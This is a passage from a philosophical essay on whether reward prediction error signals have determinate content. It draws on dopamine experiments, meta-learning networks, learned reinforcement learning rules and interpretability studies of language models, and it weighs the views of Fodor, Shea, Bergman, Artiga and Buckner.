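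The researchers then froze the weights so that this error could no longer change them. In new games, the network still tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms. It must have learned through its activity alone. The original learning process, which works across many games, had therefore produced a second one that works within a single game.

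The two processes can differ in how they learn. In a task where the levers' chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly, the frozen network learned faster when they changed quickly. Its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights. About 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the chances were. When the researchers lowered the activity of the two units that tracked this most closely, the network learned more slowly.

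The network's activity may not contain a prediction error of its own, because the inner learner could simply mix each new reward into its old estimate. Wang and colleagues compared the network with recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. They found units that correlated with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of the choice, none of which is an error. Evidence for an inner error signal would be a unit that responds less to the same reward when the network's estimate is higher, and whose removal stops the estimate from changing.

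The value units are better candidates for having content. The network uses them to choose, and training kept the weights that produce them because the resulting choices earned more reward. A value unit could therefore represent the left lever in this game as giving a certain amount of reward, and that representation would be wrong if the lever gave less.

The outer error, by contrast, changes the network's weights. Suppose the network estimates 0.6 for a press and gets 1, so that δ is +0.4. The network can raise its estimate for that lever even with its weights frozen. The tiny weight change that δ produces helps only if it improves the estimates in later games. δ can still mean that this outcome exceeded the estimate, but if it is also an instruction, it is closer to "change how estimates are formed" than to "raise this estimate".

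Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way. They use this to explain an experiment in which a monkey looked at a target on the left or right. Only one target brought juice, and which one did sometimes switched. As soon as the monkey had experienced a switch at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed too. If the estimate of reward is held in prefrontal activity, it can change immediately, and any error calculated from it will change too. On this proposal, dopamine bursts signal the difference between an outcome and an estimate held in activity, but they correct the connections that generate such estimates. Shea's argument that the signal is about an estimate still applies, but his account of what the signal instructs the brain to revise would have to change.

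### A learning rule that no one wrote

People designed the formula that produced Wang and colleagues' outer error. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaces the formula with a neural network, here called the rule network, that learns how agents should learn. For each state, an agent produces the probabilities of its actions and a list of 30 numbers, called y. The rule network takes as input the rewards, the probability of the action taken, and the lists for the present and next states. It outputs a target for y and an adjustment to the action's probability, which determine how the agent changes. The researchers train the rule network to increase the reward that agents earn after many such updates.

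The rule network's training doesn't specify what the 30 numbers should predict. The gap between y and its target plays the same role as δ, because the agent's learning reduces it. But what the gap represents depends on what y represents, which Oh and colleagues had to work out afterwards.

The researchers first fixed an agent's behaviour in a small grid with good and bad goals and let the rule update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y grew large around the squares with rewards, and these large values spread to neighbouring squares, much as true values do. This suggested that those numbers were related to future reward.

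The researchers then trained a small network to calculate true values from y and tested it on new grids. At a discount factor of 0.995, the one the agent had used, it did almost as well as a network that received ordinary value estimates. It did much better at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, so y evidently keeps some information about when rewards will come. A single value estimate loses this information. For example, when γ is 0.995, a reward of 1 on the present step and a reward of 1.1 twenty steps away are both worth about 1, but when γ is 0.9, the distant reward is worth only 0.13.

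The researchers also started y from two different random settings, and the rule brought both to almost the same result. This matters because the method doesn't guarantee that the predictions will settle. If the same situation could lead to quite different lists, it would be hard to say what any one list predicted.

These tests show that y carries information about value, but a separate network had to extract it. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes encoding statistical patterns from representing in a stronger sense. A state represents in this stronger sense only if the system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about, and if a mistake is a failure for the system itself, not just according to an observer.

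Oh and colleagues also found that the rule did much worse on the training tasks when they replaced y with an ordinary value estimate. This is evidence that the rule uses something in y beyond a single value, but the comparison doesn't identify what. It could be the timing of rewards or, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) suggests, how often the agent visits a state.

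### Predictions about the agent itself

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied the approach on a much larger scale. They developed one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a wider set of environments. The rules matched or outperformed the best human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. The researchers found that the undefined predictions tracked upcoming large rewards and the future *entropy* of the agent's choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. An agent that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that picks the same action 99 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

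A prediction of entropy concerns the agent's own future choices, so an error in it could mean that the agent was less decided than predicted. Such an error doesn't indicate whether reward was better or worse than expected, so not every error in this system is a reward prediction error. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes agents trained with Disco103 as having 600 undefined predictions, but also a standard value estimate that learns from an ordinary temporal difference error.

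The rule has a selection history because its training favoured whatever helped agents earn reward. But the predictions may have helped because they tracked large rewards, because they tracked entropy, or because of something else correlated with both. Following Shea's practical test, researchers could make the predictions more accurate about large rewards while leaving the rest of the system alone, then separately do the same for entropy. They could then compare which change helps agents learn more.

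Luo intervened on a different part of Disco103, a memory that persists from one update to the next. In a simple game of catch, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant. Agents learned well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000 when the memory was working, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo held it at zero. The memory therefore helps the rule work when rewards are small. It may do so by representing the typical size of rewards, but the experiment is better evidence of what the memory does than of what it represents.

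How specific can a signal's content be, given such a history? In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained a rule of this kind on 16 games made from random neural networks. Half of the reward depended on whether the agent's action matched a random strategy, and the other half was a random score for the state it reached. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47, but DQN, the program that learned Atari games, reached 188.

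Nothing in the random games corresponds to juice or a clean floor, and nobody wanted any particular outcome in them. Their rewards have nothing in common except being rewards, so the rule's history can support a general content such as "more return than predicted", but not one about landing a spacecraft. As with a learning rule that people wrote, any more specific content would have to come from elsewhere.

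### Error-like features in Llama

A language model might contain prediction errors even if its training involved no rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Llama 3 70B, which had learned to predict the next token. They gave it a written game with two choices per round. The first, left or right, led to a state called Apple or Orange but never brought a reward, while the second could bring one. Over 100 runs of 30 rounds each, Llama did significantly better than chance. A model that learns from temporal difference errors described its choices better than one that considers only immediate reward.

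Each layer of Llama passes on 8,192 numbers, and one concept may be spread over many of them. The researchers therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express this activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of the fitted model. Like those errors, it jumped when the rewards or the effects of the choices changed partway through a run. The correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, so the feature resembles the prediction error but can't be equated with it.

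Setting the feature to zero made Llama earn less and made its choices less like those of a temporal difference learner. Removing another feature from the same block, the one least correlated with the errors, did not make its choices less like such a learner's. This is good evidence that Llama uses the feature, but weaker evidence about what the feature represents, because losing a signal for reward or surprise could also impair learning.

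Raising or lowering the feature just after an outcome would help distinguish prediction error from surprise. If the feature represents a prediction error, raising it should make Llama more likely to repeat the choice it had just made, and lowering it should make Llama less likely to. If the feature represents surprise, raising it should make Llama learn more from both good and bad outcomes.

In a second task, Llama read the moves of simple learning programs searching for a goal in a grid, and predicted their next moves. Some features had correlations of 0.75 or more with the programs' prediction errors, and removing four of them made Llama's predictions worse. But these were the programs' errors, not Llama's own. The features might represent that a program did better than its own estimate, or only that its last move turned out well. Either would help Llama predict the program's next move.

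Llama's training history favours contents of this sort. Training kept whatever helped Llama predict text, and text often describes people who try something and react to the result. A feature that compares outcomes with a character's expectations could help predict such text, even though Llama itself received no reward. When Llama plays the game with the apples and oranges, the feature may therefore be about the player in the text, whose next move Llama has to produce.

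### A task without reward

The third task was meant to separate prediction errors from surprise. Llama read a random walk through 15 named points, arranged in three tightly connected groups, and predicted each next point. There was no reward, but a learner can still use temporal difference errors to build a successor representation, which predicts its future visits to each point. Demircan and colleagues found features with a correlation of up to 0.60 with these errors, but only up to 0.18 with surprise at the next point. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

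The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 isn't decisive, because surprise was unlikely to correlate strongly in this test. Each point led to about four others with similar probabilities, so a learner that knows the connections has a surprise of about 2 bits at every step. Llama had learned them after about 100 of the roughly 400 steps, and from then on its surprise varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. A walk in which some connections were common and others rare would be a fairer test.

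If the feature does carry these errors, "reward prediction error" is still the wrong name for it. Its calculation would have the same form as the dopamine signal's, but its content would be closer to "this point will come up more often than estimated" than to anything about reward.

### Neurons named after value and dopamine

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models, named after their supposed counterparts in the brain. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer passes on. To find value neurons, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it received less than 1 per cent of the neurons.

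Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons predict only moderately well whether it will be correct. Xu and colleagues measure this by how often a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67 and question length alone averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, length was the better predictor. Part of the signal could therefore represent how hard the question looks, which is related to the chance of success but distinct from it.

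Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, one layer at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |

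The comparison with next-token neurons makes it less likely that removing any informative set of neurons would have had the same effect. In a further test on one layer, removing value neurons impaired reasoning but hardly changed the recall of facts. But a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than a factual answer, so small faults have more chances to ruin it. It is also unclear why a model that has lost its estimate of success would become unable to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues caution that their chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and they call the evidence preliminary. They nevertheless claim in their conclusion that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward signals, which is more than the evidence supports.

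The name "dopamine neurons" goes further beyond the evidence. To find these neurons, the researchers divided solutions into paragraphs and had the model complete each partial solution several times to estimate the chance of success at that point. The prediction error for a paragraph was the change in this estimate. They then trained a second probe to predict the error, and a small set of neurons was again enough to do so. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake.

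Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3. This leaves out the cases that best distinguish a prediction error from a judgement of quality. If a model is already 95 per cent likely to succeed and writes another correct paragraph, a prediction error should be close to zero and a signal that means "this step is sound" should stay high. The equivalent case in the dopamine experiments was the fully predicted juice, which produced no burst.

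The evidence that the signal is used also differs from what the function-based theories require. The researchers had models write four versions of the next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for a random choice among the four. This shows that the signal is informative, but the researchers' search program used it, rather than the model. For the neurons to have content within the model, some later part of the model would have to use their signal, for instance to abandon a failing line of reasoning. One test would be to silence the neurons just after a mistake and count how often the model still goes back to correct it.

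The neurons' selection history is also uncertain. Some of the models had been trained with rewards for correct answers, which could have favoured an internal estimate of success. However, Xu and colleagues found that value neurons tended to occupy the same positions in two models that came from the same original model but had separate reward training. The neurons may therefore have existed before the reward training. If so, they persisted because they helped to predict text, and they might represent whether an argument reads like one that is going well.

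## Whether the remaining indeterminacy is a defect

Suppose a rat tastes saccharin for the first time and its dopamine neurons fire a burst. The burst is correct if it means "sweeter than estimated" and mistaken if it means "more nourishing than estimated". Further research on how the brain uses dopamine may rule out one of these contents, but even a complete account of the circuit and its history might fit both. Philosophers disagree about whether that would show that the theory of content is faulty or that the signal has no more specific content.

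### Fodor's demand for a single content

On Fodor's view, a theory of content fails if it cannot determine which of several contents a state has. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes his complaint that adding teleology "doesn't lead to univocal assignments of intentional content". As Fodor describes such a theory in *Against Darwinism*, a frog's intention to catch a fly differs from its intention to sun itself on a lily leaf because the two have different objects. The theory is supposed to derive each object from what selection favoured the behaviour for. If the frog's selection history fits "fly" and "small dark thing" equally well, the theory hasn't determined which one is the object.

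The demand for determinate content matters most for error. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) cites Dretske's admission that without a determinate function, one can always excuse a system from error by changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, the rat's dopamine burst would never be wrong if someone could say it was about sweetness when the rat tastes saccharin and about nourishment when it eats something rich but bland.

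The objection that a signal with indeterminate content can never be wrong succeeds only if the theorist may choose the content after the event. If the signal's history and use fix a short list of possible contents in advance, some events make all of them false, and the signal is then clearly wrong. For example, when an electrode forces the neurons to fire, nothing is sweeter or more nourishing than estimated, and no estimate has risen.

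Some philosophers also think evolutionary theory can justify a choice between descriptions more often than Fodor allows. Shapiro argues in *Darwin and Disjunction* that a state counts as the solution to a problem of selection only under particular descriptions, and that foraging theory depends on choosing the right ones. Sober (2010) rejects Fodor's later claim that selection cannot favour one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*.

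### Contents that have to fit together

Shea thinks simple systems should have somewhat indeterminate contents. A frog's prey-catching system has too few parts to support a distinction between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object", and either content explains its behaviour. Shea leaves open whether the frog's signal has both contents or a single content, which he calls "flyish", that our words are too precise to express. He doesn't accept the same indeterminacy in human beliefs, which combine concepts that people reuse in many situations.

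In a system with more parts, the contents of the parts must explain how the parts interact. In Shea's example of the coloured dots, the two parts must either both represent number or both represent density.

The formula for δ imposes the same requirement. According to Stauffer and colleagues' measurements, 0.1 ml of juice had a utility of 0 for one monkey, and 1.2 ml had a utility of 1. If the two amounts are equally likely, the expected volume is 0.65 ml and the expected utility is 0.5. Suppose the monkey gets the larger amount and the trial ends:

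| What the terms concern | r | V | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concern volume | 1.2 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.55 ml more than estimated |
| All concern utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 more utility than estimated |
| r concerns utility, V concerns volume | 1 | 0.65 ml | No meaningful difference |

The third row subtracts millilitres from utility. Letting V represent volume and δ represent utility would be just as bad. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner would add 0.05 units of utility to 0.65 ml of juice, and nothing would explain why the result was a better estimate. The recordings that supported utility over volume therefore support it for r, V and δ together.

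The same applies to sweetness and nourishment. If each of the three terms could concern either one independently, there would be eight combinations, but only two are consistent. It can be indeterminate which of these two the system has, but the terms' contents still depend on each other, because once V concerns nourishment, δ must too. Shea also rejects giving every term a disjunctive content such as "sweetness or nourishment". That would let r be correct because of sweetness while V was correct because of nourishment.

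The requirement applies only to the terms the formula combines. The signal in the taste nerve isn't one of them, so evidence that it means "sweet" doesn't determine what δ is about.

Adding a part narrows the choice only if some packages explain that part better than others. Suppose a circuit reduces r after the animal has eaten, although sugar tastes as sweet as before. This makes r less accurate if r represents sweetness, but more accurate if r represents the benefit to the body, so the second package better explains why the circuit is there. A circuit that only compares the values of actions cannot rule out shaping, because shaping changes all those values by the same amount.

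A third package uses de Font Reaulx's notion of basic value, the quantity that regulates motivation. V would then estimate basic value, and δ would represent there being more basic value than V estimated. De Font Reaulx argues that we can fully explain the psychology of Kurt, an imagined man who pursues holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. That explanation leaves open whether anything in the world makes Kurt's representations of value accurate. A package can therefore be coherent and explain behaviour without giving the signal a correctness condition in the world.

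### Bergman on living with several contents

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) argues that some signals really have several contents. He distinguishes this from a more damaging indeterminacy that the philosopher Saul Kripke described. Any set of past uses of a word fits countless rules for its future use, so if past use alone determined meaning, the word could mean anything. The frog's signal is far more constrained. It may mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", but not "distant helicopter". Bergman suggests that a talking frog could still plan a meal using a sentence indeterminate in this way.

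He infers that the indeterminacy is real from philosophers' lasting disagreement about the frog's signal. They disagree about which content is right as well as how to arrive at it, and he thinks the best explanation is that several contents are right. This argument is weaker for dopamine because researchers also disagree about what a burst does to the brain. If they don't yet know whether it corrects a value or starts a search for causes, they could disagree about its content even if it had only one.

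Bergman at first compared the frog's signal to a vague word such as "tall", but *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) largely gives up the comparison. It is unclear whether someone 180 cm in height is tall, whereas each candidate content of the frog's signal clearly meets the theory's conditions. Bergman calls the full set of candidates the signal's *indeterminacy profile*. He judges a theory by whether the contents it assigns can still explain what they are meant to explain, and whether it accounts for the contents that people actually attribute.

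The explanatory roles of content include setting a standard of correctness, making sense of behaviour and carrying information about the world. Bergman thinks a set of contents can fill all these roles, because each content sets its own standard. The burst for saccharin is correct about sweetness and incorrect about nourishment, and knowing both is more informative than knowing only one. Different contents can also suit different roles. The frog's signal is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but snapping makes more sense if an insect is there.

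Bergman's profile lists the contents of one representation at a time. To apply it to δ, we should instead list whole packages of contents for r, V and δ. Separate lists of "sweetness" and "nourishment" for each would allow all eight combinations again, because they would not show which contents go together. The choice of package matters when a mouse first tastes salty water. If V concerns fluid in the mouth, the burst improves the estimate by raising it, but if V concerns rehydration, the estimate should go down, because the drink will leave the mouse thirstier. We cannot tell whether the mouse has learned something true until we specify which package we are using.

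Bergman also argues that learning can narrow down a signal's content. He imagines a frog that learns not to snap at a speck after the pop of a BB gun, because the pellets are unpleasant to swallow. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog miss things it should have signalled. More plausibly, the signal meant "fly" or "something edible" all along, and the frog became better at detecting it.

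Learning gives a reason to reject a mere list of causes as the content of δ. A monkey's dopamine neurons come to respond to lights, tones or opening doors as the animal learns what these predict. On the list view, either the content changes with each new cue, or responding to a cue that wasn't on the original list is a mistake. On the change reading, the monkey learns new ways to detect the same kind of event. Bergman acknowledges that a defender of the list could accept that the content changes, so the argument isn't conclusive.

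### Artiga's rule for choosing one content

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks teleosemantics can do better. Like Millikan, he looks to the consumer to choose a link in the causal chain. Several properties at that link may explain the consumer's past success, so he adds a rule that the content is the one that best explains why the others occur together.

Honeybees collect water to cool their hive. The substance they collect is liquid, evaporates and lowers the temperature. Being H₂O explains all three properties, but none of them explains why the substance is H₂O, so the bees represent water. Similarly, if a dragonfly hunts only mosquitoes, being a mosquito explains why its prey is small, winged and nutritious.

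This rule could resolve the indeterminacy between sweetness and energy, because being sugar explains both why ripe fruit tastes sweet and why it supplies energy. The burst would then mean "more sugar than estimated", and the burst in response to saccharin would be an error.

But animals also learn from water, fat and protein, and no single substance explains the benefits of all of them. In a similar case, where dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers, Artiga accepts a slightly disjunctive content and notes that "bug" would be approximately accurate. The equivalent for dopamine, "more sugar or water or fat than estimated", works less well. Because δ has a size, the content would have to specify how much water is equivalent to a given amount of sugar. A common measure such as utility allows this comparison without a separate entry for every substance.

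Shea objects that the property explaining why others occur together may not be the one that matters to the animal. He imagines a frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of them in pitcher plants. It recognises the plants by their look, smell and location. The plant explains why these signs occur together, but the frog needs only water, and a pool elsewhere would suit it just as well. Shea concludes that the frog represents water.

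Artiga could answer that his rule considers only properties that explain the consumer's success, so the pitcher plant was never a candidate. But if only what the animal strictly needed can be a candidate, sugar is excluded too, because the animal needed energy and another substance could have supplied it. Sugar qualifies if the rule also allows the usual source of what the animal needed, but then so does the plant. The rule can therefore break a tie only after someone has decided which properties to compare.

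If all four links in the cleaning robot's causal chain are candidates, the rule selects "more dust left the floor than estimated", because the loss of dust normally explains the lower count, the 1 in memory and the cleaner room. δ is then wrong when glare hides the dust but correct when the robot blows it onto the shelves. The second result is debatable, since the engineers wanted a clean room. Artiga also says that when two properties explain the rest equally well, both belong in the content, so the rule doesn't guarantee a single answer.

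### Buckner and the regress of corrections

On Buckner's theory, a representation is about whatever prediction-error learning would most probably lead it to track better. Buckner's young daughter saw a tiger and called it a big kitty. Her concept already meant *cat*, because further learning would lead her to apply it to cats and not to tigers. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets cannot learn from the mistake, so its representation does not have content of this kind.

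The theory works well for V. If a lever delivers a drop on half of all presses and V is 0.2, learning moves V towards 0.5, so V is about the average number of drops per press even while it is wrong. With saccharin, the answer depends on whether the rat can learn to respond less to the taste when no energy follows. If its response fades, correction is leading it towards nourishment. If the response never fades, the theory supports only a content about taste.

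But nothing in the basic learner corrects δ, which changes V while its own formula stays fixed. A second error signal could correct δ, but if that signal also got its content from being corrected, it would need a third, and so on.

Buckner discusses a related worry about circularity. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It predicts quacking, hears none and revises its representation. The animal doesn't need to know in advance what the representation will come to track, because it only compares its predictions with what it perceives now, using simpler representations that got their contents from evolution or basic associative learning.

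In the same way, the learner can compute δ and correct V without first giving δ a content. This avoids the regress but doesn't give δ a content. Buckner leaves this gap knowingly, since he intends the theory for representations that belong to a whole agent and contrasts it with Shea's claim about the error signal.

Shea's point about fit implies that if the direction of learning shows that V concerns nourishment, δ must concern nourishment too, and no second error signal is needed. The result still depends on what corrects the reward input. In an animal, later effects on the body can change the response to a taste. In the robot, V moves towards the average of the numbers in memory, whatever they were meant to measure. Unless an engineer rewrites the reward program, future learning gives no reason to say that V is about a clean room.

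### Ties that do and do not change the verdict

Some apparent ties are only two descriptions of the same condition. Shea points out that if a certain spot is his favourite, "a fly at that spot" and "a fly at my favourite spot" pick out the same condition. Likewise, it makes no difference whether δ represents one drop more than estimated or two half-drops more.

The ambiguity that comes from shaping is almost as harmless. In the earlier chain from A to B to the end of the trial, three ways of dividing reward and value gave the same errors. They also agree about how inaccurate the estimate at B is:

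| Assignment | V(B) | Actual return from B | Error in V(B) | δ, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 too low | 0.4 |
| Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 too low | 0.4 |
| Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 too low | 0.4 |

Shaping lowers the estimate and the actual return by the same amount, Φ, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The three packages differ on whether a reward came on the way to B, but not on whether δ was correct or how far V was from its target. Buckner's theory doesn't favour any of them either, since V(B) moves towards 1 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third, with the same errors throughout.

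Other ties change when the signal counts as mistaken:

| First content | Second content | Event that separates them | Verdict on the first | Verdict on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeter than estimated | More nourishing than estimated | A rat first tastes saccharin | Correct | Mistaken |
| The new estimate exceeds the old one | The real prospects exceed the old estimate | A learned light comes on when the juice tank is secretly empty | Correct | Mistaken |
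| The count of specks fell more than estimated | The room became cleaner than estimated | Glare hides the dust | Correct | Mistaken |

A tie between two contents can become harmful without any change in the brain. In a forest where everything sweet is rich in energy, the two contents in the first row always lead to the same verdict. They lead to different verdicts once somebody introduces saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy.

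Two possible contents can also differ without affecting whether the signal is wrong. Bergman discusses a case from the philosopher Manolo Martínez, in which a speck moves too fast for any frog to catch. Past catches don't determine how the frog's signals should map onto such speeds. Similarly, an electrode could cause a larger burst than any food ever did. If bursts represented up to ten extra drops of juice in the past, a burst twice as large as the largest of those might represent 20 drops or, if the scale levels off, only 12. The animal's history may not determine which, but the burst is wrong either way because no juice came.

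The harmful ties matter even by Shea's standards, because Shea wants misrepresentation to explain failure, as when people with delusions struggle because they are badly wrong about the world. If a rat goes hungry while working for saccharin, we can say that its signals were wrong about nourishment, or that they were right about sweetness in a place where sweetness no longer meant food. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, but the signals were wrong only on the first, so a theory that allows both leaves open whether misrepresentation explains the rat's failure. Fodor's complaint is fair there, but it doesn't apply to the ambiguity from shaping, where every package gives the same verdict on δ.
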